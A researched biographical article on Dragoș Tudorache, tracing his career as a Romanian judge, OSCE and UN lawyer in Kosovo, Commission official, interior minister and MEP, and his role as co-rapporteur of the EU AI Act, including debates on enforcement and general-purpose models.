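# Dragoș Tudorache: from Romanian judge and minister to co-rapporteur of the EU AI Act

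## Judge, lawyer in Kosovo and Commission official

Dragoș Tudorache, born on 14 January 1975, is a Romanian lawyer and former politician who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. He sat in the Parliament from 2019 to 2024. Before that, he was a judge, an international lawyer in Kosovo, a European Commission official and a minister in Romania. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* lists him as diplomatic adviser to Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission. He joined Séjourné's cabinet, the commissioner's personal team of political advisers, in 2024.

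### The AI Act and how the EU makes law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds companies and public authorities in every member state. It entered into force in August 2024. It regulates uses of AI according to their risk, banning a few and setting requirements for a longer list of high-risk ones in fields such as banking, insurance, education and critical infrastructure. In May 2026, Tudorache used a bank loan to explain this approach to a group of teenagers, in a conversation that appears in Burcă's *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism*. He argued that if a bank lets an algorithm set the interest rate, customers need some guarantee that skewed training data will not make them pay more than their neighbours. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks.

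Three institutions make a law of this kind. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the bill. The Parliament, made up of directly elected members (MEPs), and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each work out their amendments. The bill becomes law only if both approve the same text. To agree on one, their negotiators usually meet with the Commission behind closed doors, in meetings called trilogues.

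The rapporteur is the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position on a bill and serves as its chief negotiator in the trilogue. Rapporteurs have one vote like any other member, but they gain influence by writing the first draft and putting together compromises that other political groups will support. Two MEPs can share the role, and Tudorache was one of the two co-rapporteurs on the AI Act, acting for the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE).

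### The court in Galați

The fullest account of Tudorache's career before politics is a dated list of his degrees and posts in *Ioan Dragos Tudorache nominated as interior minister*, which the Romanian news service ACTMedia published when the prime minister chose him in 2016. Nominees normally supply such lists themselves, so this one is little more authoritative than the short biographies that conferences and institutions print for him, though its dates make it easier to check. A 2002 news report corroborates one of the Kosovo posts, and an EU agency's papers corroborate a later one in Brussels. The dates and titles of the other posts come from the list.

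Tudorache says he was born in Bârlad, a town in Vaslui County that some biographies confuse with the county's capital. He earned a law degree from the Alexandru Ioan Cuza University in Iași in 1997. ACTMedia also lists a master's degree in EU law, cum laude, from Stockholm University in 1999 and another from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania in 2015. Wharton is a business school, so the subject of the second master's is probably wrong.

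He became a judge in Galați, a city on the Danube, in the year he graduated. Romania, like much of continental Europe, recruits many of its judges from young law graduates rather than experienced lawyers. Even so, Tudorache recalls some amazement that he had become a judge at 22.

He gave up his judgeship after three years. In 2026 he told the teenagers that colleagues at the court had asked how he could walk away from a position for life that carried status. In Burcă's published account, he answered that judging was the most fascinating of the legal professions but limited what he believed he could do and what he wanted to do. He did not complain in that account about the court or political pressure on it.

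ACTMedia's dates overlap, listing him as a judge in Galați until 2002 and in Kosovo from 2000. He probably stopped working as a judge in 2000, since three years on the bench from 1997 would end then, which agrees with the Kosovo date and his other biographies. He may have formally kept the post for a time while on leave, but neither source gives that explanation.

### Kosovo, 2000 to 2005

Kosovo was then a province of Serbia, within Yugoslavia, with a large Albanian majority. Yugoslav and Serbian forces had fought Albanian insurgents there, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia until those forces withdrew. On 10 June 1999 the UN Security Council put the province under a UN mission, UNMIK, which acted as its government, brought in international police and prepared elections for a local assembly. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental security body,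 worked under UNMIK as what it called the "Institution-building Pillar". Its work included training the new police and monitoring human rights. In August 1999 it also began training judges and prosecutors, in a programme that became the Kosovo Judicial Institute in February 2000.

Tudorache arrived in Kosovo at 25. In 2026 he described a place with no administration, state or institutions, where the OSCE and the UN built a country from scratch. He also said that he came immediately after the bombing, but it stopped in June 1999 and he turned 25 in January 2000, so he arrived at least six months later. However, Kosovo's courts continued to apply the Yugoslav Criminal Code, as he explained at the time.

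Those courts were among the mission's hardest problems. Many Serb judges had left or refused to serve, and the remaining judges, mostly Albanian, had to try Serbs accused of crimes against Albanians soon after the war, while their own community watched. OSCE and UNHCR's *Ninth Assessment of the Situation of Ethnic Minorities in Kosovo*, which covers September 2001 to April 2002, treated this as a matter of minorities' physical security as well as justice, and argued that only fair and public trials of suspects in inter-ethnic crimes could secure the rule of law. In April 2001, a joint US-OSCE team had gone to Kosovo to identify which parts of the justice system were obstructing the rule of law, and it reported its findings in *Judicial Assessment Mission II*.

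From 2000, the UN responded by putting foreign judges and prosecutors in Kosovo's own courts, where they handled cases that local colleagues could not try safely or without suspicion of bias. This was unusual, because in earlier missions, including Bosnia, foreign lawyers had only advised, monitored or supervised local courts.

Tudorache first worked in monitoring. According to ACTMedia, from 2000 to 2003 he headed a unit and coordinated an "analysis cell" in the OSCE mission's department for the rule of law and human rights. The department's Legal Systems Monitoring Section reviewed how the courts were working and published its findings. This gave it a say in reform, but it had no power over individual cases.

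In September 2002 RFE/RL (2002), the American-funded broadcaster, interviewed him by telephone about one of those reviews, an OSCE study of war crimes trials in Kosovo since 1999. It misspelled his name and introduced him as a legal analyst and co-author of the study. The study covered 17 trials with 30 defendants. Many of the trials had ended in acquittal or been sent back by higher courts. The study found that the early trials had been severely flawed and that procedure had since improved substantially.

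Much of the interview concerned charging. Tudorache said some prosecutors had undercharged, using arson or destruction of property where they could have used the war crimes statutes, while others had overcharged, alleging genocide without a clear description of the facts or a serious legal assessment. Genocide requires proof of intent, which he thought would be very hard to establish against an individual unless the crimes were widespread and an organisation or system was behind them. He also wanted clearer indictments because a well-built one gives the prosecutor an outline of the evidence to bring at trial.

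Kosovo's Supreme Court reversed convictions over possible inconsistencies in witness testimony, but it had only summaries of that testimony because verbatim transcripts were expensive. Some defendants could not call witnesses they needed, often Serbs living in Serbia, because the courts lacked adequate arrangements to transport and protect those witnesses.

In 2003 he moved to the UN mission, where he headed the legal department of its team of international judges until 2005. ACTMedia's list gives the title and dates but doesn't describe the work. From the title, he seems to have run the lawyers who supported the judges, and nothing in the list indicates that he sat as a judge in Kosovo.

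Later biographies describe his work in Kosovo in grander terms. OECD's *Dragoș Tudorache* and Techsylvania's *Dragos Tudorache* (2021), written for a policy website and a technology conference, both say he "built and led" the legal departments of the OSCE and UN missions. That is close to the UN title in ACTMedia's list, but it goes further than the evidence for the OSCE, where ACTMedia lists him as head of a unit within a department and RFE/RL identified him as an analyst and co-author.

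### Bucharest before accession

From March 2005 to May 2007 Tudorache worked in Bucharest as task manager for justice and anti-corruption at the Commission's delegation, its representative office in a non-member country. Romania signed its EU accession treaty in April 2005 and joined on 1 January 2007.

Justice was the sensitive part of Romania's accession. The other member states doubted that Romanian courts and prosecutors would act against corrupt politicians, and the treaty allowed them to delay accession by a year if Romania fell seriously short of its commitments, including judicial reform. Romania joined on time, but the Commission kept its justice system under special monitoring. A task manager in a delegation typically follows reforms in one field and manages the EU-funded projects in it. Tudorache's personal contribution is less clear. He told Burcă's young audience that he took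 the post to take part in his country's accession and was happy to have contributed, but he named no reform or project.

### Brussels: the databases and eu-LISA

In May 2007 he moved to Brussels to join the Commission's department for Justice, Freedom and Security, whose migration and security side later became the Directorate-General for Migration and Home Affairs (DG HOME). He first coordinated the Schengen Facility, a temporary fund that helped new member states pay for controls at the Union's external borders. From March 2009 to November 2013 he headed the unit for large IT projects, which handled the Schengen and visa databases.

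The databases exist because the countries of the Schengen area have given up routine checks at the borders between them. Someone who enters through one country can travel on to the others, so police and border guards in all of them need the same information. The Council of the EU's *IT systems to fight crime and secure EU borders* describes the three systems that matter here:

- The Schengen Information System (SIS) holds alerts about wanted or missing people and about objects such as stolen property, with instructions on what an officer who finds them should do: arrest the person, protect them, or seize the object. In 2022 officials searched it close to 35 million times a day, and the alerts in it number just under 86.5 million.
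- The Visa Information System (VIS), in operation since 2011, supports decisions on short-stay visas. It lets authorities compare biometric data, so that one person cannot easily use another's visa.
- Eurodac holds the fingerprints of asylum applicants. It shows whether someone has already applied in another member state, which helps to settle which country must examine the claim.

While Tudorache was head of unit, the Commission was building a second generation of the SIS and extending the VIS to consulates region by region. Both needed a permanent operator, so in October 2011 the Parliament and the Council created the agency now called eu-LISA, with its seat in Tallinn, its technical site in Strasbourg and a back-up site at Sankt Johann im Pongau in Austria. Its main task was to keep the three systems running day and night.

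Tudorache's best-documented Commission post was interim executive director of eu-LISA. The founding regulation made the Commission responsible for setting up the agency and allowed the Commission to lend an official as temporary head. eu-LISA's *Work Programme 2012* names "Mr Ioan-Dragos Tudorache" as interim executive director from 16 April 2012. Its *Activity Report 2012* (2013) gives the same date but does not name him. According to the report, the interim director had the formal power to approve the lists of candidates fit for hiring. In July and early August 2012 he approved nine lists, drawn from about 2,000 applicants, for managers, security staff, IT specialists and IT support. Job offers went out immediately.

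His authority was limited because the Commission held the agency's budget, organised the meetings of its management board and negotiated with Estonia, France and Austria over the sites. Those talks were slow, and the agency got its premises later than planned. Recruitment went better, and by the end of the year 39 people had started work and another 35 had accepted offers.

The post was temporary. The board chose Krum Garkov, a Bulgarian, from 68 applicants to be the permanent director. He appeared before LIBE in July and took over on 1 November, when Tudorache had been in charge for six and a half months. A month later eu-LISA became legally responsible for the VIS and Eurodac, although French and Commission staff continued to run them day to day into 2013. It took on the new SIS in May 2013. The job that Tudorache's biographies describe as managing "the establishment of eu-LISA" lasted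 less than a year, within a project that DG HOME directed.

### The migration crisis

After his work on the databases, Tudorache led DG HOME's international affairs unit from November 2013 to March 2015, and then its unit for coordination and strategy. The second post put him near the centre of the department just as arrivals across the Mediterranean became the EU's main political emergency.

The European Commission presented its European Agenda on Migration on 13 May 2015 and the first measures to carry it out two weeks later, according to its own timeline (2015). The measures included a plan against smugglers, the relocation of asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states that would examine their claims, and the resettlement of refugees from countries outside the EU. National leaders agreed in June to go ahead, and interior ministers followed in July. Dimitris Avramopoulos,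 the commissioner in charge, later told MEPs that the relocation proposals covered 160,000 people in total and that the first "hotspots", centres where officials register new arrivals, would soon open (*Statement by Commissioner D. Avramopoulos*).

It is unclear how much of this passed through Tudorache's unit. His biographies say the Commission "entrusted" him with leading it during the crisis, and ACTMedia dates the post from March to November 2015, which covers the drafting of the agenda and the first months of its execution. None of these sources attributes a particular proposal to him. He probably coordinated the work while the commissioner and the national governments made the main policy choices.

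In 2026 Tudorache told an audience that, during the years of Islamic State propaganda, the EU had asked online platforms to sign up to a voluntary code, and that the companies had all agreed but then done too little. He gave this experience from his department's field as one reason for putting the rules on AI into law.

In November 2015 he left Brussels to join the government that Dacian Cioloș was forming in Bucharest. Two months later, Avramopoulos told LIBE that relocation "is not working" and pressed the member states to keep their promises, Agence Europe reported in *Avramopoulos accuses EU of dragging heels on migrant issue* (2016). Over the holidays, 3,000 to 4,000 people a day had reached Greece.

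## Government minister and party politician in Romania

### A government of non-party experts

The government that Tudorache joined in November 2015 came to power after a deadly nightclub fire in Bucharest. The fire broke out on 30 October during a concert at Colectiv, and 64 people died that night or later. Police made several arrests over permits that officials had allegedly issued improperly, according to *Romania* (2015), a report by the investigative journalism network OCCRP. Tens of thousands of people protested against corruption, and Victor Ponta, the Social Democratic prime minister, resigned on 4 November.

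President Klaus Iohannis asked Dacian Cioloș, a former EU agriculture commissioner who belonged to no party, to form the next government. Cioloș chose ministers for their expertise, and they were to govern until the parliamentary election of December 2016 while the parties reformed themselves and tried to win back voters. Parliament approved the cabinet on 17 November 2015 with 389 votes in favour, although PressOne's *Guvernul Cioloș, "tăierea moțului" prezidențial* (2015) described the party leaders' speeches that day as full of resentment.

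The ministers had no party of their own in Parliament, and Parliament's support for them did not last. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates democracies, described conflict between government and Parliament throughout 2016. That summer the Senate refused, for the first time since 1989, to let a government issue ordinary ordinances (decrees with the force of law) during the parliamentary recess. The other chamber later allowed them within limits. The cabinet relied instead on emergency ordinances, which take effect at once and go to Parliament for approval afterwards. It issued 98 in a year, and Freedom House criticised it for continuing its predecessors' excessive use of them. One of the 98 reorganised the secret service in the ministry that Tudorache ran by then.

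### Head of the Prime Minister's Chancellery

Tudorache was in the cabinet from the start, as chief of the Prime Minister's Chancellery. Romania Insider's *Romania’s appointed Prime Minister announces his cabinet of specialists* (2015), published two days before the vote, lists him in that post. He came straight from his unit in DG HOME. Cioloș was a commissioner in Brussels from 2010 to 2014, while Tudorache was a head of unit there, so they may have known each other from the Commission, but the press reports of Tudorache's appointments do not explain how Cioloș came to pick him.

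The Chancellery is the prime minister's staff office. Its head coordinates with the ministries on the prime minister's behalf and has no policy field of his own. Cioloș later said that he sent Tudorache to the interior ministry partly because Tudorache had worked closely with it in this job.

Tudorache's personal record at the Chancellery is hard to separate from the government's. In February 2016 the government announced an anti-poverty programme meant to lift over 500,000 people out of severe poverty or the danger of social exclusion by 2020. In March it opened a website with budget data for over 13,000 public institutions. It also set up what Freedom House calls the "Paper-Shredding Committee", which looked for paperwork to abolish in business and public administration and created an online platform and apps to reduce the burden on citizens. Some of this work probably went through the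 Chancellery, but Freedom House attributes none of it to Tudorache.

Freedom House improved Romania's score for national governance from 3.75 to 3.50, on a scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst, partly because decisions had become more transparent. But it listed the lack of public administration reform among the government's failures, said frequent reshuffles had slowed some ministries, and warned that a new Parliament might not keep the reforms.

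### Interim minister of communications

Tudorache got his first ministry in one of those reshuffles, in July 2016, when Cioloș replaced four of his 22 cabinet members. Cioloș said the four had generally done a good job but that the team needed fresh blood, according to Radio Romania International's *Changes in Romania's government* (2016). One of them was Marius Bostan, the minister for communications and the information society. Cioloș had new ministers ready for the other three posts but gave Bostan's to Tudorache, who stayed on as head of the Chancellery.

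Tudorache took the oath as interim minister on 7 July, according to Radio Romania International's *July 7, 2016 UPDATE* (2016). His biography on the OECD website omits the word "interim" and lists the post beside the other two as if they were equal. The Romanian constitution limits interim ministers to 45 days, so his term could have run only until about 21 August. Delia Popescu then became the permanent minister.

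As interim minister, Tudorache had the ordinary powers of the office but only six weeks to use them. The ministry was responsible for communications and digital policy and for several state companies. Earlier in the year, Cioloș and Bostan had gone through its priorities, which included better corporate governance in those companies, according to the local broadcaster Secunda TV. Tudorache inherited these priorities, but no decision from his tenure can confidently be attributed to him. The post was his only one in the Romanian government with a digital brief. His interest in AI dates from his time as a minister, when he read an article on the subject.

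### The interior ministry and its secret service

Petre Tobă, a career police officer, resigned as interior minister on 1 September 2016. His resignation followed a criminal case about the ministry's secret service, the Department for Intelligence and Internal Protection (DIPI). In May, anti-corruption prosecutors had sent Tobă's predecessor, Gabriel Oprea, to court over money from the service's budget. They wanted classified documents as evidence and accused Tobă of aiding an offender by refusing to start the procedure for declassifying them (Radio Romania International, 2016).

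Freedom House later wrote that Tobă and 24 officers had been indicted for embezzlement and aiding an offender. Reports from September 2016 describe a narrower accusation against Tobă, concerning only the documents. The prosecutors did not get the documents quickly from the courts either. Stiripesurse's *Supreme Court orders start of merit trial of former IntMin Oprea* reports that the preliminary judge refused to act on their request for declassification and left the question to the trial.

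Cioloș first considered appointing an interim minister for a few weeks. He decided against it because the ministry had to prepare for an election and, he said, a temporary head would prolong the uncertainty. He wanted a civilian, for objectivity and balance. He also admitted that he had little choice, since few outsiders would agree to lead a difficult ministry for four months.

He announced Tudorache's name on 6 September. Online biographies date the appointment to 6 or 17 September, but *September 7, 2016 UPDATE* (Radio Romania International, 2016) reports that Tudorache took the oath before President Iohannis on 7 September. Popescu (2016) noted in *Romanian PM appoints new interior minister* that Paul Gheorghiu, the director of the prime minister's office, was due to replace Tudorache at the Chancellery.

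The new post carried far more direct power than the Chancellery. The interior minister is in charge of the police, the gendarmes (a military force that keeps public order), the border police and the emergency services. The ministry's official priorities for 2016 included fighting organised crime, terrorism and illegal migration, and supporting that year's elections.

Migration was the part of the job closest to Tudorache's work in Brussels. In Radio Romania International's *Romania has a new interior minister* (2016), he described several recent incidents in which groups of migrants had tested Romania's western border. He thought new routes might open, depending on events in Turkey and Greece, and said the border police had to be ready. He proposed talks with Serbia about joint patrols, but it is unclear whether the patrols followed.

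Tudorache made more progress with DIPI, which he had promised to streamline as a priority on the day he took the oath. The government then adopted Emergency Ordinance 76/2016, which in November replaced DIPI with the General Directorate for Internal Protection (DGPI). Emergency ordinances are acts of the whole cabinet, but this one restructured a service under his authority and matched the priority he had announced two months earlier.

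The interior ministry's *Notă de fundamentare* (2017) describes the new body, DGPI, as a specialised national security body with its own legal personality, subordinate to the ministry, that identifies, counters and removes threats and vulnerabilities. The ministry wrote the memorandum to support a later government decision on uniforms, badges and identity papers for its military staff. DGPI's *Raport de evaluare a activității* for 2020 summarises the work as intelligence, counter-intelligence and protection within the ministry's fields.

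So Romania kept a restructured secret service inside its interior ministry. The change outlasted the government that made it. The next Parliament, with a majority led by the Social Democrats, approved the ordinance with amendments as Law 194/2017, and DGPI's *Buletin informativ 2025* (2025) shows the service still operating more than eight years later. It is harder to judge whether the reform dealt with the problem that had brought down Tobă, because these official papers describe the service's legal status and tasks but do not show whether it managed its money better than DIPI or became more willing to hand documents to prosecutors.

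### The December 2016 election

Tudorache's first priority was the parliamentary election on 11 December. Romania's Electoral Authority organises the vote, while the interior ministry protects polling stations and keeps order. He promised to set up a command cell in the ministry to work with the Authority, and said it would be neutral towards the parties.

Critics had objected to Tudorache before he started. Cioloș mentioned rumours that he was sending "his man" to influence the election, and answered that Tudorache would not stand for Parliament, would stay until the end of the government's term and would then "tend to his own business". He also asked Tudorache to meet the party leaders and explain how he planned to prepare the vote.

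The suspicion had some basis, and the campaign gave it more. The National Liberal Party (PNL) and the new Save Romania Union (USR) both adopted Cioloș's programme and used his image. Cioloș insisted he was nonpartisan but promoted the programme at their rallies, which Freedom House called "a rather ambivalent game". Tudorache, the minister responsible for policing the vote, therefore owed his job to a man whom two of the competing parties were using in their campaigns.

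Tudorache responded by putting local police under closer central supervision. Three days before the vote, he announced that the ministry would deploy about 45,000 staff (Gheorghe, 2016, *IntMin Tudorache*). About 21,000 would guard polling stations, 12,000 would keep public order and 11,000 would serve in specialist teams or as reserves. He also ordered a team from the ministry's inspection body and the national police headquarters to each county to work with its chief inspectors. Four regional teams, in Cluj, Iași, Timișoara and Bucharest, would take on incidents that the county forces could not handle. He said he wanted to remove any suspicion about how local police commanders made their decisions.

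The vote went well, according to Freedom House. Complaints fell by 22 percentage points from 2012, and Romania's score for its electoral process improved from 3.25 to 3.00. Turnout was 39 percent. The Social Democrats won 221 seats, 12 short of a majority, and reached a majority with an allied party. PNL did much worse than in June's local elections, and USR came third with 9 percent. The Social Democrats were the Cioloș government's main opponents, so their landslide is fairly good evidence that the interior ministry had not tilted the result.

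Tudorache can take only part of the credit. He was clearly responsible for deploying police on election day, but an electronic system to detect people voting twice had already been used in the local elections, three months before he became minister. Recording the ballot count was new in December, but Freedom House does not say who was responsible for it. The government had also opened 123 more polling stations abroad, after widespread problems for Romanian voters there in 2014, and introduced postal voting under a 2015 law. Slightly over 110,000 people voted abroad, from a diaspora of at least 600,000, and only 8,889 had asked to vote by post.

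### From PLUS to REPER

Tudorache left the ministry on 4 January 2017, when a Social Democratic government under Sorin Grindeanu took office. He had kept the promise not to stand in the election. The next two years are the least documented part of his career. His OECD biography goes directly from the Romanian government to his election to the European Parliament in 2019.

Cioloș started a civic platform called România 100, then a political movement, and finally launched the Freedom, Unity and Solidarity Party (PLUS) on 15 December 2018. Tudorache joined immediately and entered the internal contest for places on its list for the 2019 European election. Several others from the Cioloș government did the same, including the former labour minister Dragoș Pîslaru and Alin Mituța, who had run the prime minister's private office. Ramona Strugariu also competed.

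The contest mattered because Romanians elect their MEPs from national lists and cannot change the order of the names, so a party's own selection largely decides who gets in. PLUS ran in an alliance with USR, and the two parties had to divide the best places between them. Tudorache was fifth on the joint list. On 26 May 2019 the alliance won 22.4 percent of the vote and eight seats, enough to elect him. It finished third, a fraction of a percentage point behind the Social Democrats, a strong result for PLUS five months after its launch.

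In the European Parliament, the alliance's members joined Renew Europe, the liberal and centrist group, and Cioloș became its president. He stepped down in October 2021 to lead his party in Romania. Stéphane Séjourné, the French MEP who later brought Tudorache into his Commission cabinet, succeeded him, and Tudorache became one of the group's vice-presidents.

PLUS and USR merged in 2021, and the combined party took the name USR. Cioloș won its leadership that autumn but resigned in February 2022, after the party's leading body rejected his plans. In May he left USR and announced a new party, REPER, whose name stands for "Renewing Romania's European Project".

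Tudorache went with him, as did Mituța, Pîslaru and Strugariu, so profiles that still describe Tudorache as a USR politician are wrong about his last two years in the Parliament. The split had little effect on his position there, because both parties' MEPs stayed in Renew Europe, and he remained vice-president of the group and co-rapporteur on the AI Act. In the European election of June 2024, REPER fell below the 5 percent threshold and won no seats, and Tudorache's term as an MEP ended that July.

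## Leading the European Parliament's work on artificial intelligence

### The special committee

Tudorache was drawn to AI in 2016, when he was interior minister, by an article predicting that the technology would change societies, economies and government itself, and that states would have to become a kind of platform for delivering services. He told the story in *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an interview with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The event announcement, Romanians of DC's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragoș Tudorache* (2022), gives the date as 19 September 2022. By his own account, he knew little about the technical side of AI, but he made AI and its place in geopolitics the goal of his term when he entered the Parliament in 2019.

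He said he pushed hard for a special committee on AI. He was not alone. Petitjean and Fontana traced the plan for a set of special committees to Klaus Welle, the Parliament's secretary-general, and Antonio Tajani, its former president, in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*. In early 2020 the three largest groups shared out the chairs, and Renew Europe got the AI chair. The talks then stalled because the Social Democrats wanted a committee on AI alone, while Renew wanted it to cover digital policy more broadly.

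The committee's eventual name, the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), included something each side wanted. The Parliament set it up in June 2020 by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions (European Parliament, *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence*). Its members chose Tudorache as chair by acclamation in September (European Parliament, *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*).

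AIDA had 33 members and a 12-month term, which the Parliament later extended by six months (Agence Europe, *Extension of special committees*, 2021). It could study AI's effects on the economy, compare other countries' strategies and recommend long-term goals, but it could not amend bills. Tudorache called it "a good place to educate ourselves as legislators".

The committee's final report was drafted by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, rather than by Tudorache, and adopted in committee in March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss’ report adopted in European Parliament committee*. The full Parliament adopted it on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

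The European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022) concluded that the EU had fallen behind the United States and China and risked having to follow technical standards set elsewhere, often by undemocratic governments. It recommended regulating AI according to the risk of each use, passing new digital laws as regulations, ensuring consistent enforcement across the EU, and increasing research funding. It also warned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

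These recommendations resemble what Tudorache later argued for in the AI Act. However, the Commission had already proposed the Act as a regulation built on levels of risk in April 2021, a year before the vote, so the report had little influence on its basic design. The report probably helped Tudorache mainly by giving him 18 months of work on the subject before the Parliament's detailed work on the bill began.

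AI was only part of his parliamentary work. His speaker profile at MIT Technology Review lists him on the committees for foreign affairs and civil liberties, the subcommittee on defence and the delegation for relations with the United States. He also sat on the inquiry into governments' use of Pegasus and similar spyware, and was interested in Moldova.

### Two committees, two rapporteurs

The Parliament took seven months to decide which committees should handle the AI Act (Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021)). The bill was drafted as a product-safety law, so it went first to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). But it also covered police use of facial recognition, AI in courts and AI at borders, which fell to the civil liberties committee (LIBE). The legal affairs and industry committees also wanted to lead.

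Tudorache nearly missed the job, as minutes of an IMCO meeting show (European Parliament, *Pöytäkirja*, 2022). In October 2021 the committee chairs recommended that IMCO share the lead with legal affairs, leaving LIBE with a smaller role. On 1 December the leaders of the political groups overruled them and gave IMCO and LIBE joint control. Stéphane Séjourné had recently become Renew's leader, but the minutes do not record who argued for the decision.

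Tudorache, who had in his words "pitched" to be rapporteur, took the role for LIBE, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, took it for IMCO. Their opening statements, in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), differ slightly in emphasis. Benifei spoke first of protecting citizens and consumers, and Tudorache of balancing fundamental rights with Europe's competitiveness. They published one draft report in April 2022 and then circulated joint compromise texts to the other groups. They do not seem to have divided the bill by chapter.

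At CSIS, Tudorache hoped that the Parliament would agree its position by the end of 2022 and that the trilogue would finish by the end of 2023. The Parliament reached its position about six months later than he had hoped. IMCO and LIBE adopted the text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The full Parliament approved it unchanged on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023)).

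The trilogue nevertheless met his target date. Tudorache and Benifei negotiated for the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, a Spanish secretary of state, negotiated for the Council. The last round ended in a deal on 8 December 2023. It took 37 hours, according to *The European AI Act is here!*, a statement by the commissioner in charge (Breton, 2023). The Parliament gave its final approval on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions.

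### What Tudorache wanted from the law

The CSIS interview is the fullest statement of his views from the negotiations. He described the law's levels of risk as a pyramid. Banned uses, such as subliminal manipulation, were at the top. High-risk systems came next, and companies could sell them if they documented them, entered them in a European database and explained them to users. A smaller group, including deepfakes, needed only some transparency. He estimated that the bottom level held 80 to 90 percent of all AI, which the law would leave alone.

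He gave no source for that figure, which depends on how broadly the law defines AI. His reasoning was that AI should not be regulated unless it affects the interests of individuals. A system that looks for rust on factory parts, for example, would be exempt, and he was trying to write an explicit filter for such industrial uses into the text.

Tudorache wanted to help companies in other ways too:

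- **Test environments.** In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops a product under a regulator's eye and can make mistakes without penalty. Tudorache thought the Commission had included the idea as something of an afterthought. He wanted sandboxes at national, regional and city level, open to a lone engineer as well as a large firm. A bank's credit-scoring tool might turn out to need more compliance work than its maker expected, or less, and the regulator would learn from the case either way.
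- **Self-assessment.** Companies would check for themselves whether most high-risk systems met the rules. Other MEPs wanted outside inspectors, which Tudorache considered an extra burden.
- **A shared definition.** He wanted to define AI much as the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, already did, so that European rules would fit those of its partners.

He did well on all of these. The final law requires every member state to provide a sandbox and allows self-assessment for most of the listed high-risk uses. The definition follows the OECD's approach, as eucrim's *AI Act* notes. Other liberals and many governments wanted the same things, so these were not personal victories. In Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2024), Svenja Hahn, a German MEP who followed the bill for Renew in IMCO, also counted the definition and the sandboxes as successes, but she had wanted a law even friendlier to innovation.

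### From the "European AI Center" to the AI Office

Tudorache had less success with enforcement. The Commission's bill left it to national authorities, with a European board to coordinate them. He told CSIS that the EU should not adopt this model, because under the GDPR, its data protection law, companies working in several countries had got different answers about the same rules. He argued that 27 regulators would split the market again, and that 27 governments would mostly lose to private firms in competing for scarce AI experts.

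In his amendments he instead proposed a "European AI Center" to ensure that the law was interpreted the same way everywhere. Companies that develop AI and representatives of the people it affects would sit on its board alongside member states. He wanted them present when the EU updated the list of high-risk uses, because he thought officials could not keep up with the technology alone. He didn't say in the interview how the centre would stop companies from using their seats to weaken the rules that applied to them.

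This went well beyond the joint draft of April 2022. That draft gave the board a bigger role and made the Commission responsible for cross-border cases, according to MLex's *Predictive policing AI tools to face ban under EU Parliament draft report* (2022).

The co-rapporteurs later took up much of his idea under the name AI Office. According to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, they proposed a body just short of a new EU agency, with its own legal personality, budget and staff. It would support national authorities and, when they seriously disagreed about who should handle a case, issue a binding decision within three months. It would consult companies and civil society twice a year, a much smaller role than the seats Tudorache had wanted for them.

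Conservative MEPs had previously resisted an AI agency because of its cost. In February 2023 the co-rapporteurs reduced the role of the proposed AI office. Bertuzzi (2023) suggested in *AI Act* that they may have done this to address concerns about resources. The Commission would now make the binding decision when national authorities disagreed about a dangerous system that broke the rules. The office would still decide when they disagreed about a system that followed the rules but posed a severe risk. Bertuzzi considered this inconsistent and attributed it to political bargaining. The Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the office, mainly to monitor and support the law's application.

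Under the final law, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the member states' own authorities supervise most other AI, including nearly all high-risk uses. The Commission created the office in early 2024 as part of one of its departments, so it has no legal personality of its own. A board of national representatives coordinates enforcement, and a forum of companies and civil society groups can only advise.

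Tudorache got central enforcement for large AI models, which had played little part in his argument for it. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers in five countries may still deal with five regulators, the situation he had wanted to prevent.

### General-purpose models

In September 2022 Tudorache still thought regulation should depend on a system's purpose. He told CSIS that someone who only writes code, which others then train and put to a risky use, should be "regulation free". The duties would fall on whoever gave the system its purpose. This was slightly at odds with the April draft, in which he and Benifei had opposed any blanket exemption for general-purpose AI (European Parliament (2022)). The two positions are compatible only if makers of general models escape most duties in practice because they rarely choose the final use.

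OpenAI released ChatGPT ten weeks after the interview. Its underlying model could write advertising, computer code or legal advice, so a law that applied only once someone chose a purpose for the model would cover its developer late or not at all. Companies that built products on such a model would also be responsible for flaws that only its developer could examine or fix.

By May 2023 the Parliament's text included duties for developers of foundation models. They would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register their models in an EU database. Developers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that the content was machine-made, design the models not to produce illegal material, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

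In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models as such. They wanted the law to regulate applications, and companies to follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France and Germany were partly concerned for their own young developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The three governments' argument was close to Tudorache's own in 2022 that the risk lay in how a model was used.

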